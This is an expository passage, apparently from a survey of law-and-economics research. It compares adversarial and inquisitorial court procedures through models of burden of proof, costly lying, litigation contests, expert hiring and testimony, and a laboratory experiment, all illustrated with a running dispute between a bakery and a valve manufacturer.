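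An arbitrator who is as well informed on average discovers the truth with probability 0.6, whether the valve is sound or faulty. He too is left without proof in 40 disputes, but 20 of his involve sound valves and 20 involve faulty ones, so he gets 20 wrong however he decides them, an error rate of 0.20. The adversarial judge does better with her 40 because she knows which side should have been able to produce proof. Shin writes that the burden of proof lets her extract "the maximal informational content from apparently inconclusive contests".

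The judge loses this advantage if she puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. If she puts it on the bakery, as the usual rule for claimants requires, she is wrong in 30 disputes. If she tosses a coin whenever nobody proves anything, she is wrong in 20, as often as the arbitrator. A judge who is unsure which party is better informed therefore does better than the arbitrator only if she identifies that party correctly more than half the time.

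The advantage also depends on how unequally the parties are informed. In the next table, their average chance of having proof stays at 0.6 while the manufacturer's chance rises and the other side's falls.

| Manufacturer's chance of proof | Bakery's chance of proof | Error rate, burden on manufacturer | Error rate, arbitrator informed with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
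| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The advantage disappears when both parties have a 0.6 chance of proof. Silence is then equally likely whether the valve is sound or faulty, so placing the burden of proof on either side doesn't help. This tie comes from the simplified example. Shin's own model also allows for noisy signals, and he reports a strict advantage.

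In the 1996 working-paper version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin attributes the result to increasing marginal returns to a party's information. The same happens in the example if the bakery's chance of proof stays at 0.6 and the manufacturer's rises from zero. Up to 0.6, the judge gains nothing, because she keeps the burden on the bakery and errs only when the valve is faulty and the bakery can't prove it. Beyond 0.6, she moves the burden to the manufacturer, and each further tenth saves her 5 mistakes in 100 disputes. For the arbitrator, every additional tenth saves 5 mistakes. A given total of information is therefore worth more to the adversarial judge when one party holds most of it.

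Rivalry matters less in this example than one might expect. Because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, the bakery wins whether or not it proves the fault, so the error rate would still be 0.10 if the bakery never had any proof. The gain comes from treating a party's silence as suspicious. The same suspicion drives disclosure by a single party in Milgrom and Roberts, but it is weaker here because the silent party may have no evidence to show.

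An arbitrator could sometimes use the same reasoning. If his investigation could prove soundness with probability 0.8 and a fault with probability 0.4, he would treat an unsuccessful search as a sign of a fault and also err in only 10 disputes. If a manufacturer fails to produce its test report when ordered to, a continental judge can hold that against it, just as an American judge can. The example favours the adversarial procedure only where the parties' access to proof is known to be lopsided and the official's is not. This is plausible if one party keeps the records and the official starts with no evidence and has no power to demand them.

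### What the neutral investigator is allowed to know

In Shin's comparison, the judge has two sources of information under the adversarial procedure and one under the inquisitorial. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, give both procedures the same number of searches. In their benchmark, each party searches once for proof of the true state of affairs, while a truthful investigator searches twice.

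Suppose the valve is faulty and any single search finds proof with probability 0.6. If the bakery's engineer finds the proof, he shows it. If only the manufacturer's engineer finds it, he hides it, so the judge sees proof in 60 per cent of such disputes. The neutral investigator has nothing to report only if both his searches fail, a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the judge sees proof in 84 per cent. The two engineers together find the same evidence, but the investigator does better because he hides none of it.

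The same calculation reverses the ranking in the burden-of-proof example. An investigator who could make both the manufacturer's search (0.8 chance of success) and the bakery's (0.4) would find nothing in 12 disputes out of 100 and leave the judge wrong in 6. The rivals leave her wrong in 10, and the arbitrator, who makes only one search, leaves her wrong in 20. A truthful official who knows everything both parties know can never serve the judge worse than they do, because he can tell her all of it, while they tell her only part.

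Whether Shin's comparison or Iossa and Palumbo's is fairer depends on the official's access to what the parties know. The owner of the bakery will tell his own lawyer about the smell of gas he noticed in March, and may tell a court-appointed engineer if it helps his claim. The manufacturer's staff are less likely to tell that engineer about a cracked batch. If the official can search as widely as both sides together, there is little informational reason to use advocates. If the official can search only about as widely as one side, Shin's argument holds. Iossa and Palumbo also find the parties useful where the judge may be biased, because parties who can appeal will look for evidence that she has abused her position.

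### When parties can distort the evidence

Shin expected his result to weaken if parties could misrepresent their evidence, and called this "an important limiting factor". Vaccari's *Competition in costly talk* (2023), the published version of his earlier paper, examines this possibility. In its model, two opposed parties know the facts perfectly and the judge knows nothing. Each party can misstate the facts, at a cost that is zero for the truth and rises with the size of the misstatement.

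Vaccari's introductory example fits the bakery dispute if a single score measures how far the facts favour the bakery. The bakery deserves to win if the score is positive, and the manufacturer if it is negative. Each party reports a score to the judge, who must rule for one of them. We can put his units into dollars by supposing that winning is worth $100,000 to either party, and that misstating the score costs $100,000 per full point, in fees to accommodating experts and damage to reputation. When the two reports conflict, the judge averages them, so the party with the more extreme report wins.

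Suppose the true score is 0.5. To beat an honest bakery, the manufacturer would have to report a score below −0.5. Misstating the score by more than a full point would cost more than the case is worth, so the manufacturer tells the truth. The bakery then has no lie to counter and does the same. Whenever the score is at least half a point from zero, both parties are honest and the judge decides correctly.

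At a true score of 0.25, the manufacturer can beat an honest bakery by reporting just under −0.25, which costs a little over $50,000. The bakery can prevent this by exaggerating its score to 0.75. The manufacturer would then have to spend the full $100,000 to match it, so it gives up and tells the truth. But then the bakery has wasted its money and would prefer to tell the truth too. If it does, the manufacturer can profit from lying again, so no fixed pair of reports is stable.

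In equilibrium, each party chooses at random whether to lie, and tells the truth half the time. When they lie, the bakery reports a score between 0.25 and 0.75 and the manufacturer one between −0.25 and −0.75, with every value in the range equally likely. The bakery must sometimes lie to defend itself, even though it is in the right. A quarter of the time, the manufacturer lies while the bakery is honest, and the manufacturer wins. Another quarter of the time, both lie, and the manufacturer wins half of these contests. The judge is therefore wrong with probability 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5 per cent, although both parties know that the bakery should win.

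By the same formulas, the error rate is 18 per cent at a score of 0.4 and approaches 50 per cent as the score approaches zero. If scores between −0.5 and 0.5 are all equally common, the judge errs in one third of these close disputes. If close disputes make up 60 per cent of her caseload, she errs in 20 per cent of all disputes, the same rate as an arbitrator who discovers the truth with probability 0.6 and guesses otherwise. An arbitrator who discovers the truth more often does better than the rivals.

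Vaccari proves that, for any finite cost of lying, the judge is less accurate than she would be with full information, at least in the equilibria he considers robust. A sufficiently well-informed investigator can come closer to that accuracy. This confirms Shin's suspicion, but Vaccari lets the quality of the investigation rise as high as it needs to and doesn't show that real officials reach that level. He does, however, assume that the rivals always know the facts, an advantage they lack in Shin's model.

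The model also has equilibria in which the judge always decides correctly, and Vaccari has to explain why he discounts them. In one of them, the bakery reports a score of 1 whenever the true score is between 0 and 1, the manufacturer always tells the truth, and the judge rules against the bakery if it reports a score below 1. A report of 1 is convincing because a bakery in the wrong would have to spend more than $100,000 to make it.

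Suppose the true score is 0.3 and both parties report 0.3. To sustain the equilibrium, the judge must rule against the bakery even though its opponent agrees that it deserves to win. She would have to believe that the manufacturer had incurred a cost to lie in the bakery's favour. If she concludes, more sensibly, that only the bakery has departed from the usual pattern, she rules for it. The bakery then has no reason to exaggerate, and the equilibrium breaks down. Vaccari shows that every equilibrium in which the judge is always right fails this test, except when a party can remain silent at no cost, because the judge can then listen to one side while the other says nothing. Even a tiny cost of silence removes this exception.

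How far the result applies depends on which rulings the judge can make and how much lying costs. Vaccari's judge can make only two rulings, so the parties compete to move her across the line between them. A judge who can award any amount can correct for predictable exaggeration, as in Emons and Fluet's earlier model of falsified testimony. If misstating the score cost $200,000 per point, the parties would lie only when the score was between −0.25 and 0.25, and the error rate across the same caseload would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Penalties for perjury, or cross-examination that exposes lies, would therefore strengthen the case for rivals.

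### When neither rival can reveal the truth alone

So far, each party could present its evidence to the judge without anyone's cooperation. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show how important this is. The persuaders in their model start with no private knowledge, and each chooses what information to communicate, as a firm might commission a public test without knowing the result. They find that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, and identify the condition that determines which results are guaranteed.

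Competition never leaves the judge with less information than collusion would, whatever each persuader wants, if (roughly) each one can produce alone any more informative result that the whole group could, whatever the others are doing. Suppose the persuaders would have revealed more by colluding. Their combined payoff would then be at least as high, and if it is strictly higher, at least one of them must gain from the additional information. He can reveal it alone, so he does. The same condition governs the effect of adding another persuader.

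An invented variation on the bakery case shows how competition can fail without it. Of 100 fires, the valve caused 60, the assembler's bad fitting caused 10, and poor maintenance caused 30. If the judge has no other evidence, she blames the most likely cause, and the valve's manufacturer pays every time. A laboratory could find the true cause of each fire by using an unused valve from the manufacturer together with the assembler's fitting records, but neither is informative alone. Neither firm knows what the test would show.

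| Who bears the loss | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Valve manufacturer | 100 | 60 |
| Assembler | 0 | 10 |
| Bakery | 0 | 30 |

If one company owned both firms, it would order the test, because the test would reduce the number of fires it pays for from 100 to 70. When the firms are separate, the manufacturer wants the test, but the assembler would go from paying for no fires to paying for 10, so it withholds its records and the test never happens. The judge then wrongly blames the manufacturer for 40 fires, whereas she would have blamed nobody wrongly if the two firms had colluded. The bakeries won't press for the test either, because they recover their losses in all 100 cases without it and in only 70 with it.

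The judge can't rely on suspicion here, as she could with the manufacturer's internal report. The assembler refuses in every case, before it knows what the test will show, so she can't infer from its refusal who caused a particular fire. She would have to make refusing more expensive. If she ruled that a firm that withholds its half of the test must bear the whole loss, the assembler would hand over its records, because it would then pay for 10 fires rather than 100.

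## The case for a neutral investigator: waste, distortion and unequal means

Tullock objected to the cost of advocacy, since one side is always paying to mislead the court. Suppose the bakery's valve really was faulty, and the manufacturer pays an expert $20,000 to cast doubt on this. If he succeeds, the court reaches the wrong decision. If the bakery pays a second expert $20,000 to answer him, the judge returns to the view she held before either testified, and the parties have spent $40,000. A neutral investigator has no reason to hire either expert.

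Economists have since modelled this complaint and two others: that parties distort the evidence they present, and that a rich party can afford more of it than a poor one. Most of these models assume that the judge or investigator is diligent, which Dewatripont and Tirole doubted.

### A contest over a fixed prize

Parisi treats a lawsuit as a contest and writes the weight on the judge's own findings as I, which runs from 0 (purely adversarial) to 1 (purely inquisitorial). The part of the award that depends on the parties' evidence goes to each side in proportion to its spending. If R is the amount at stake, the bakery spends B and the manufacturer spends M, this part of the case brings the bakery

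(1 − I) × R × B/(B + M).

Suppose R is $100,000 and the judge makes no inquiry of her own. If each side is spending $10,000, another $1,000 would raise the bakery's share from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a gain of $2,381. The manufacturer has the same reason to spend more. They stop at $25,000 each, where another $1,000 would gain only about $980. Together they have then spent half the amount in dispute, and the split is the same as if each had spent $1,000.

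Each side spends (1 − I)R/4, where R is the amount at stake and I is the weight the judge gives her own findings. In a $100,000 dispute, the two sides together spend $50,000 if that weight is zero, $25,000 if it is 0.5 and $10,000 if it is 0.8. Additional rivals increase the loss. When N claimants compete for one fixed sum, they spend (N − 1)/N of it, so five relatives fighting over a $100,000 estate spend $80,000. But claimants who share a single claim, as in a class action, may spend too little because each hopes the others will pay.

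Defenders of the adversarial procedure often compare it to competition between sellers. Parisi replies that competing sellers can create value, while litigants only divide an existing sum. He thinks advertising is a closer comparison, since much of what one firm spends on it offsets what its rival spends.

The contest explains why parties spend so much, but it doesn't show that they waste the money. In the formula, a dollar buys the same share whether the case is good or bad, and the merits affect the award only through the judge's own findings. In practice, a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one. Parisi himself accepts that a litigant's efforts can inform the court and often expose flaws in the opponent's evidence.

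Parisi therefore asks how much weight a society should give the judge's inquiry, relative to the parties' evidence, if it values correct decisions as well as low costs. The best answer is usually a mix of the two. The judge's inquiry should count for more when many claimants compete for the same sum, and when courts are good at finding and assessing evidence. It should count for less when courts screen the parties' evidence strictly, as with rules against hearsay, because screening already discourages the parties from buying weak evidence. Parisi also tends to favour giving the parties more weight in prominent cases, where a mistake can mislead many people about the law, though this depends on whether publicity adds more to the value of their efforts or the judge's.

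These conclusions assume that the judge works exactly as hard as society would want. Posner accepted that an investigating judge could, in principle, stop when the next piece of evidence would cost more than it was worth. The parties, by contrast, may search too much or too little. But a judge on a flat salary may stop much earlier. Parisi acknowledges that if judges serve their own interests or lack information, there may be no weight that leads both the judge and the parties to put in the right amount of effort.

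### A head start for the party in the right

Economists adapted this contest for an experiment published in 2022. They replaced the proportional split with an all-pay auction, in which neither side recovers what it spends and only the winner takes the prize. The judge's inquiry gives the party in the right a head start. If damages are 100 and the head start is 20, the party in the wrong must spend at least 20 more than its opponent to win. A larger head start represents a more inquisitorial procedure.

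Total spending in this auction is, on average, the damages minus the head start. The party in the wrong will never spend more than 100, so the party in the right can guarantee a win by spending just over 80, which leaves it a gain of about 20. Competition reduces the expected gain of the party in the wrong to zero. On average, then, the two sides together keep 20 of the 100 at stake and spend the other 80.

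Neither side can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would either outbid it slightly or give up, so each varies its spending at random. When the head start is 20, each side spends nothing a fifth of the time. Otherwise, the party in the wrong spends between 20 and 100 and the party in the right spends between 0 and 80, with every amount in each range equally likely.

| | Head start of 20 | Head start of 70 |
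|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 80 | 30 |
| Spending by the party in the wrong | 48 | 25.5 |
| Spending by the party in the right | 32 | 4.5 |
| Chance that the party in the right wins | 52% | 74.5% |

This supports Tullock's complaint about who does the spending. The party in the wrong does 60 per cent of the spending with the small head start and 85 per cent with the large one. With the small head start, the two sides spend 80 on a decision barely more accurate than a coin toss.

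However, the rules of the game guarantee that spending does harm. The judge's inquiry always favours the right side, so the head start would decide every case correctly if neither side spent anything, and she can't learn anything from the parties' evidence. If her inquiry instead favoured the wrong side in two cases out of five, then with a head start of 70 the party in the right would win only 55 per cent of the time, and evidence that corrected the judge would be valuable.

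Within this model, the best reply to the charge of waste is that expensive trials give people a reason to avoid them. If a trial would cost the two sides 80 in total, any settlement that divides this saving leaves both better off. When the defendant is in the wrong, the patient or customer who sues him expects a net gain of 20 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 100, so both would prefer to settle for any amount between 20 and 100. With a head start of 70, that range narrows to between 70 and 100. Rational parties would settle in both cases, but people who misjudge their chances are more likely to settle when the range is wide.

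### Doctors and patients in the laboratory

The experimenters recruited 234 students in Lausanne to play doctors and patients. Each student played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners, 20 with a chance to settle and 20 without. The doctor first decided whether to take care, at a random cost between 20 and 90. Taking care reduced the probability of harm from 50 to 10 per cent. If harm occurred, the patient sued for 100, knowing whether the doctor had taken care. Each student played under only one treatment, either the adversarial one, where the head start was 20, or the inquisitorial one, where it was 70.

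| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per litigant | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending, with no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Actual spending, after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Average settlement paid by careful doctors | 58.1 | 37.6 |
| Average settlement paid by careless doctors | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Doctors taking care, with no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
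| Doctors taking care, with a chance to settle | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The students spent more than the theory predicts in both treatments. In the adversarial treatment without settlement, the two litigants together spent about 106 on a prize of 100. The larger head start reduced spending by 12.5 per litigant, half the predicted amount. Students spent even more after settlement failed, perhaps because the failure made them angry, or because those who went to trial were the toughest negotiators.

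The party in the right won more often in the inquisitorial treatment than in the adversarial one, at rates close to the predicted 74.5 per cent. In the adversarial treatment it still won more often than the predicted 52 per cent, because some students fought less hard when they were in the wrong. Patients suing a careful doctor should have spent more than patients suing a careless one, but they spent about 13 less. Careless doctors behaved more as Tullock would expect, spending about 26 more than careful ones.

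The experiment tested how litigants respond to an accurate judge. No one played the judge; the experimenters always gave the head start to the party in the right, and made it larger in the treatment they labelled inquisitorial. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an investigating judge, who has more control, decides more cases correctly.

Students settled 7.5 percentage points more often when trials were expensive, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the experimenters controlled for other factors. It was also too small to make up for the cost of the remaining trials. In the adversarial treatment, 49 per cent of cases went to trial and the litigants spent about 149 on each, an average of 73 across all cases, compared with about 58 in the inquisitorial treatment.

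The settlement terms are another problem for this defence. A careful doctor would owe nothing if the court decided correctly, but careful doctors who settled in the adversarial treatment paid 58 on average, and careless doctors paid only 21 more. In the inquisitorial treatment the difference was 39, so settlements there reflected the doctor's conduct more closely.

The theory also predicts that a larger head start will make doctors more careful, since care gives them an advantage in court. The results support this less than they appear to in the table. Without settlement, a doctor in the model takes care if it costs less than 42 in the adversarial treatment and less than 47 in the inquisitorial one. The actual costs were multiples of ten, so none fell between these limits and the model predicts no difference, yet the observed difference was statistically significant. With settlement, the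 limits are 26 and 41, which should have made care three times as common in the inquisitorial treatment, but the observed difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Paying to exaggerate

Parties who distort evidence can waste money even if they never fool anyone. In Vaccari's model, lies cause mistakes because the judge must rule for one side or the other. In the 2011 version of their paper on falsified testimony, Emons and Fluet instead consider a judge who can award any amount and knows how far the parties are likely to exaggerate.

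Both parties know the right award, while the judge knows only how awards in such cases vary around an average. The parties decide whether to testify under the adversarial procedure, while the judge decides which parties testify, if any, under the inquisitorial one. She doesn't search for evidence herself. The model therefore compares two ways of controlling partisan evidence and includes no neutral investigator.

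Suppose first that the parties can't lie and that testifying costs $15,000. The right award follows a bell curve with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. If the bakery deserves $80,000, it gains by paying $15,000 to prove it. The manufacturer then stays silent, because it would be spending $15,000 to tell the judge what she already knows. The two parties never both testify, a result Emons and Fluet kept in the version they published in 2020.

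If the right award is between $35,000 and $65,000, neither party testifies, because neither would pay $15,000 to change the award by a smaller amount. The judge awards the average, $50,000. This fits the complaint of Mirjan Damaska, a scholar of comparative procedure whom Parisi quotes, that the adversarial judge sees a world "illuminated by two narrow beams of light", with little attention to neutral information. In the model, though, the parties' silence saves money in the cases where the judge's mistakes are smallest.

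With these numbers, one party testifies in 45 per cent of disputes. Their testimony removes about 90 per cent of the judge's average squared error, because the parties testify only in the disputes where the average award would be furthest from the right one. The cost of testimony averages about $6,800 per dispute, compared with $15,000 if the judge summons one party every time.

The better procedure depends on how much harm wrong awards do. Emons and Fluet assume that the harm rises with the square of the error. In this example, if awarding $50,000 in every case would cause less than about $7,500 of harm per dispute, the judge should refuse to hear anyone. If it would cause more than about $86,000, she should always summon a party, to avoid even the small errors that remain when neither party chooses to testify. Between those amounts the adversarial procedure is better, because the parties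 use what they know to decide when testimony is worth its cost.

Now suppose the parties can exaggerate, and that overstating a claim by $10,000 costs $2,500 and by $20,000 costs $10,000. If the judge summons only the bakery, it exaggerates until adding another dollar to the claim costs it a dollar, which happens at $20,000. The judge expects this, deducts $20,000 and awards the right amount. The bakery has spent $10,000 on exaggeration and gained nothing, but an honest claim would leave it worse off, because she would deduct $20,000 from that too.

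A party that chooses to testify exaggerates less. The judge knows that a bakery deserving less than $65,000 would have stayed silent, so she believes a claim of exactly $65,000. A bakery that deserves about $72,400 claims $85,000. The exaggeration approaches $20,000 only when the right award is very large. The parties testify in the same disputes as before, and still never both in the same dispute, because the judge can work out the right award from one exaggerated claim.

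An inquisitorial judge can reduce exaggeration by summoning both parties and averaging their claims. Each dollar of exaggeration then changes the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates by $10,000. Together they spend $5,000 on exaggeration, half what one party spends when testifying alone. But each party must also pay a fixed cost to testify, so hearing both is cheaper than hearing one only if that cost is below $5,000. Emons and Fluet likewise conclude in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* that the judge should hear both parties when the fixed cost is low and only one when it is moderate.

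This option can make the inquisitorial procedure better no matter how much accuracy matters. Emons and Fluet find that this happens when testifying is cheap, exaggeration makes up much of its cost, and the correct awards vary widely. Under the adversarial procedure, one party then testifies in almost every dispute and often exaggerates by nearly the full $20,000. The inquisitorial judge can hear both parties for less, or hear neither if accuracy isn't worth the expense. If testifying is expensive, or most correct awards are close to the average, the adversarial procedure is again better when accuracy matters moderately.

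These results support having an active judge more than they support removing the advocates. Emons and Fluet note that a judge who could choose between refusing testimony, summoning the parties and letting them decide whether to testify would combine the advantages of both procedures. They also assume that she knows exactly how much to deduct from each claim for exaggeration. If she doesn't, averaging the two claims gives some protection, since equal exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out.

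Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, find that cross-examination can make decisions worse. Defenders of the adversarial procedure usually cite it in answer to the charge of distortion, because it lets each party expose the other's lies. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the parties spend money to acquire information and then choose what to disclose. The prospect of cross-examination makes them less likely to acquire information, and the questioning too often makes a truthful party look like a liar. If a party's own advocate may question it again afterwards, more information reaches the judge, but they find that decisions may still be no better than without cross-examination. The benefit depends on how well questioning separates truth from falsehood.

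### Who can afford to search

The calculations so far assume that both parties can pay for as much evidence as they want. Demougin and Deffains examine criminal courts, where that is often untrue. They found the adversarial procedure cheaper for a given level of justice, but they note that a defendant's wealth limits what he can spend on investigation. This can leave some defendants with too little justice, raise the total cost to society and create large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may then be the better choice, because the state controls all spending on investigation.

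An invented example shows how the cheaper procedure can produce worse results. Two innocent defendants each have an alibi witness, and a day of searching has a 30% chance of finding the witness. A day costs $1,000 if a defendant pays for it and $1,250 if the state does. One defendant can afford one day and the other nine, and both pay in advance.

| | Days for the poor defendant | Days for the rich defendant | Total cost | Chance of finding each witness |
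|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants pay | 1 | 9 | $10,000 | 30% and 96% |
| State pays | 4 | 4 | $10,000 | 76% and 76% |

On average, the defendants find 63 per cent of the witnesses and the state finds 76 per cent, even though the state pays a quarter more for each day. The state does better because it can move the money to where it is most useful. The rich defendant's ninth day raises his chance of finding a witness by less than 2 percentage points, whereas a second day would have raised the poor defendant's chance by 21 points.

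Unequal means also change the result of Parisi's contest. Suppose the bakery can afford to spend only $5,000 and the judge relies entirely on the parties. The manufacturer's best response is to spend about $17,400, which reduces the bakery's share of the $100,000 from 50 to 22 per cent, however strong its case is. Total spending falls from $50,000 to about $22,400, which makes the trial look less wasteful although it is also less fair. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of a procedure when one side has run out of money.

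A judge who investigates can protect the poorer party. If she gives half the weight to her own inquiry and correctly finds that the valve was to blame, the bakery receives about $65,800 instead of $22,400. Parisi expects poor litigants to benefit when judges rely less on the parties' evidence, because richer litigants can hire better advocates. This protection again depends on the accuracy of the judge's inquiry.

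Defenders of advocacy can reply that the remedy for unequal means is to finance the poorer side. The bakery's lawyer works for a third of the award, so she can pay for the search herself if the claim is good enough. A poor criminal defendant has no award to share and needs legal aid. Legal aid keeps the advocate but gives the state control over much of the spending, so it could also correct the inequality in the example. We need evidence from real courts to judge how well it works, which depends on how much the state pays and how the fee affects the lawyer's incentives.

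Public funding doesn't guarantee a thorough search under either procedure. Voters may object to spending money on people accused of crimes, and neither a legal aid office nor an investigating magistrate can search for longer than the government will fund. If the state in the example paid for one day of search for each defendant, it would spend $2,500 and treat them equally, but each would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding the witness.

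## The case that neither arrangement wins everywhere

Several economists have worked out when each arrangement does better. Their answers depend on conditions that are measurable in principle, such as how the evidence scatters around the truth, how much a search costs and how well the judge can compare two arguments.

### Two extremes against an average

Kobayashi and Froeb treat the choice as a statistical problem. Each adversary shows the judge only its most favourable piece of evidence, so her decision rests on two extremes. A neutral investigator gives her the average of everything he found.

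The midpoint between the extremes is a simple stand-in for the adversarial decision. Suppose ten engineers estimate what the valve's manufacturer owes the bakery, and their estimates scatter evenly over a range $100,000 wide, centred on the right figure. With the width of the range set to 1, the variance of the midpoint of n estimates is 1/[2(n + 1)(n + 2)], and the variance of their average is 1/(12n). For ten estimates, the variances are 1/264 and 1/120, so the midpoint is more accurate. An investigator who averages the estimates would need 22 of them to match it.

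The extremes do well because no estimate can fall outside a fixed range. The highest and lowest of ten estimates usually lie close to the ends of that range, which determine its centre, and the other eight add no information about it. *Information inequalities in a family of uniform distributions* (Akahira and Takeuchi, 2001) shows that in large samples of this kind, essentially no method has a smaller average squared error than the midpoint of the two extremes.

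If the estimates instead follow a bell curve, the extremes are often flukes, and the average is more accurate. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) for ten estimates.

| How the estimates scatter | Midpoint of the extremes | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over $100,000 | $6,200 | $9,100 |
| Bell curve with the same variance | $12,400 | $9,100 |

Measurements with many small sources of error tend to follow a bell curve, and the adversaries would then have to pick their extremes from about 70 estimates to match the investigator's ten. Hard limits are more plausible where professional rules stop an expert from going beyond a certain figure.

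The midpoint also works only if both sides collect the same number of estimates. Suppose the estimates scatter evenly, but the bakery submits the highest of ten, while the manufacturer can afford only two and submits the lower one. The midpoint is then about $12,100 too high on average, and a judge who doesn't know how many estimates each side collected can't correct for it.

These comparisons count the evidence people find, but if the judge's time is scarcer than the parties' money, it makes more sense to count the evidence she reads. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find that when errors are bell-shaped, the highest few of a larger set of observations tell her more than the same number picked at random. If the judge reads one report and knows that the bakery chose the highest of ten, she can subtract the expected exaggeration, and the remaining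 variance is about a third of a random report's. With exponential errors, which have a long upper tail, the same selection raises the variance by more than half.

When a party submits a single report, choosing it from a larger set always helps the judge if −log F is log-concave and always harms her if −log F is log-convex, where F is the probability that an error falls below a given level. Roughly, selection helps when large errors in the party's favour are rare enough.

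### Judges who must choose between interpretations

Sometimes everyone has the same evidence and the parties dispute only what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between two interpretations, one from each party. If the court can always tell which one fits the evidence better, both parties propose the best interpretation, because a rival could beat an exaggerated interpretation with a more plausible one. The court then does as well as a neutral expert would.

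A court that makes mistakes gives each party a reason to exaggerate. In the model, the manufacturer wins with probability M^k/(M^k + B^k), where M and B measure how well each side's interpretation fits the evidence and k measures the court's skill. If the manufacturer's interpretation fits twice as well, it wins half the time when k is 0, two thirds when k is 1, and 97 per cent when k is 5.

The two sides' exaggerations cancel out if plausibility falls equally fast in both directions. Otherwise the decision is biased towards the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the court becomes more skilled or the evidence accumulates. The argument for a neutral expert is therefore strongest where the evidence is thin and the judge can't evaluate it, although the comparison assumes the neutral expert interprets the evidence correctly.

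### Who hires the expert

Kim's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (2014) lets advocates and judges choose how hard to search for evidence, and finds two advantages to the adversarial system. Advocates search harder than the judge would, and the judge learns something when an advocate presents no evidence. But advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case. Where this problem is serious, Kim finds that the inquisitorial system is more accurate despite its weaker incentives to search.

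*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015), a later paper by the same economist, compares letting each party hire one expert with letting the judge appoint up to two at the same price. The parties can hide a finding but can't alter it. In this model, the cost of an expert largely determines which effect matters most.

Suppose the valve is sound in 60 of 100 disputes and faulty in the other 40. An expert finds something half the time, and the finding is right four times in five. A win is worth $100,000 to a party, and a correct ruling is worth the same to the judge. The bakery bears the burden of proof.

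Without an expert, the judge would rule for the manufacturer every time. One expert would report a fault in 22 of the disputes, rightly in 16 and wrongly in 6. The bakery would win all 22, so it would pay up to $22,000 for an expert. The judge would gain 16 correct rulings and lose 6, a net gain of 10, so she would pay at most $10,000.

In general, let m be the probability that the valve is sound, e the chance that an expert finds something, and p the chance that the finding is right. When m is at least one half, the bakery is willing to pay e[(1 − m)p + m(1 − p)] of the stake if the manufacturer has no expert. The judge is willing to pay e[(1 − m)p − m(1 − p)] for a first expert. The next table applies Kim's formulas to the example.

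| Price of an expert | Experts the parties hire | Mistakes in 100 disputes | Experts the judge appoints | Mistakes in 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $4,000 | 2 | 29.2 | 2 | 24.2 |
| $4,000 to $5,800 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 24.2 |
| $5,800 to $10,000 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| $10,000 to $22,000 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Above $22,000 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

When experts are cheap, concealment determines which arrangement does better. If both parties hire an expert, the manufacturer's expert finds a fault and the bakery's finds nothing in 11 disputes. The manufacturer hides the finding and wins all 11, 8 of them wrongly. A judge who saw the finding would rule for the bakery and be wrong in only 3.

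With one expert, it makes no difference who hires him. The bakery's silence may mean that its expert found nothing or that he found the valve sound, but the manufacturer should win either way. The silence raises the judge's estimate of the probability that the valve is sound from 60 to 69 per cent, but it doesn't change her ruling. Drawing an inference from silence makes her more accurate only when the inference is strong enough to reverse her decision, as it was in the lopsided disputes used to illustrate Shin's argument in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*.

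When an expert costs between $10,000 and $22,000, the parties' system is clearly more accurate but not clearly better. At $15,000 per expert, the bakeries spend $1.5 million over 100 disputes to prevent 10 mistakes worth $1 million in total. They spend this much because they also value the 6 disputes they wrongly win. Kim accepts that litigants' eagerness to search may not benefit society. The extra searches are worth their cost only if the judge undervalues accuracy, as a judge on a flat salary may.

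Who hires the expert can also affect which mistakes the court makes. Suppose there are 100 criminal defendants, 40 of them innocent, and all experts are equally good. A judge who appoints one expert convicts whenever the expert finds nothing, because most defendants are guilty. She convicts 24 innocent people and acquits 6 guilty ones. If the prosecution hires the expert and bears the burden of proof, the judge convicts 4 innocent people and acquits 36 guilty ones. This makes 40 mistakes instead of 30, but the result is better if convicting an innocent person is more than one and a half times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. However, the improvement comes from the burden of proof, which a court that appoints its own expert could also adopt.

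### One adviser who disagrees

A judge can also rely on a single adviser whose opinion differs from hers. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision maker who can't pay for effort or evidence. Her adviser wants the right decision as much as she does, but he starts with a different belief about what it is. He searches at his own expense and can hide what he finds but not alter it.

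Suppose the judge expects the right award to be $50,000 and the adviser expects $70,000. Each puts a standard deviation of $20,000 on their own estimate. An engineer's reading would have the same standard deviation, so each would move their estimate halfway towards it.

In units of $10,000, the adviser's expected squared error from uncertainty alone is 4, and a reading cuts it to 2. An adviser who agreed with the judge would gain only this 2. The dissenter also expects the reading to persuade her. Without it, he believes her award will be $20,000 too low, which adds 4 to the squared error. With it, their disagreement shrinks to $10,000, which adds only 1. His total gain from a reading is therefore 2 + 3 = 5. The general formula, if the judge sees every reading, is

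ρσ² + (2ρ − ρ²)d²,

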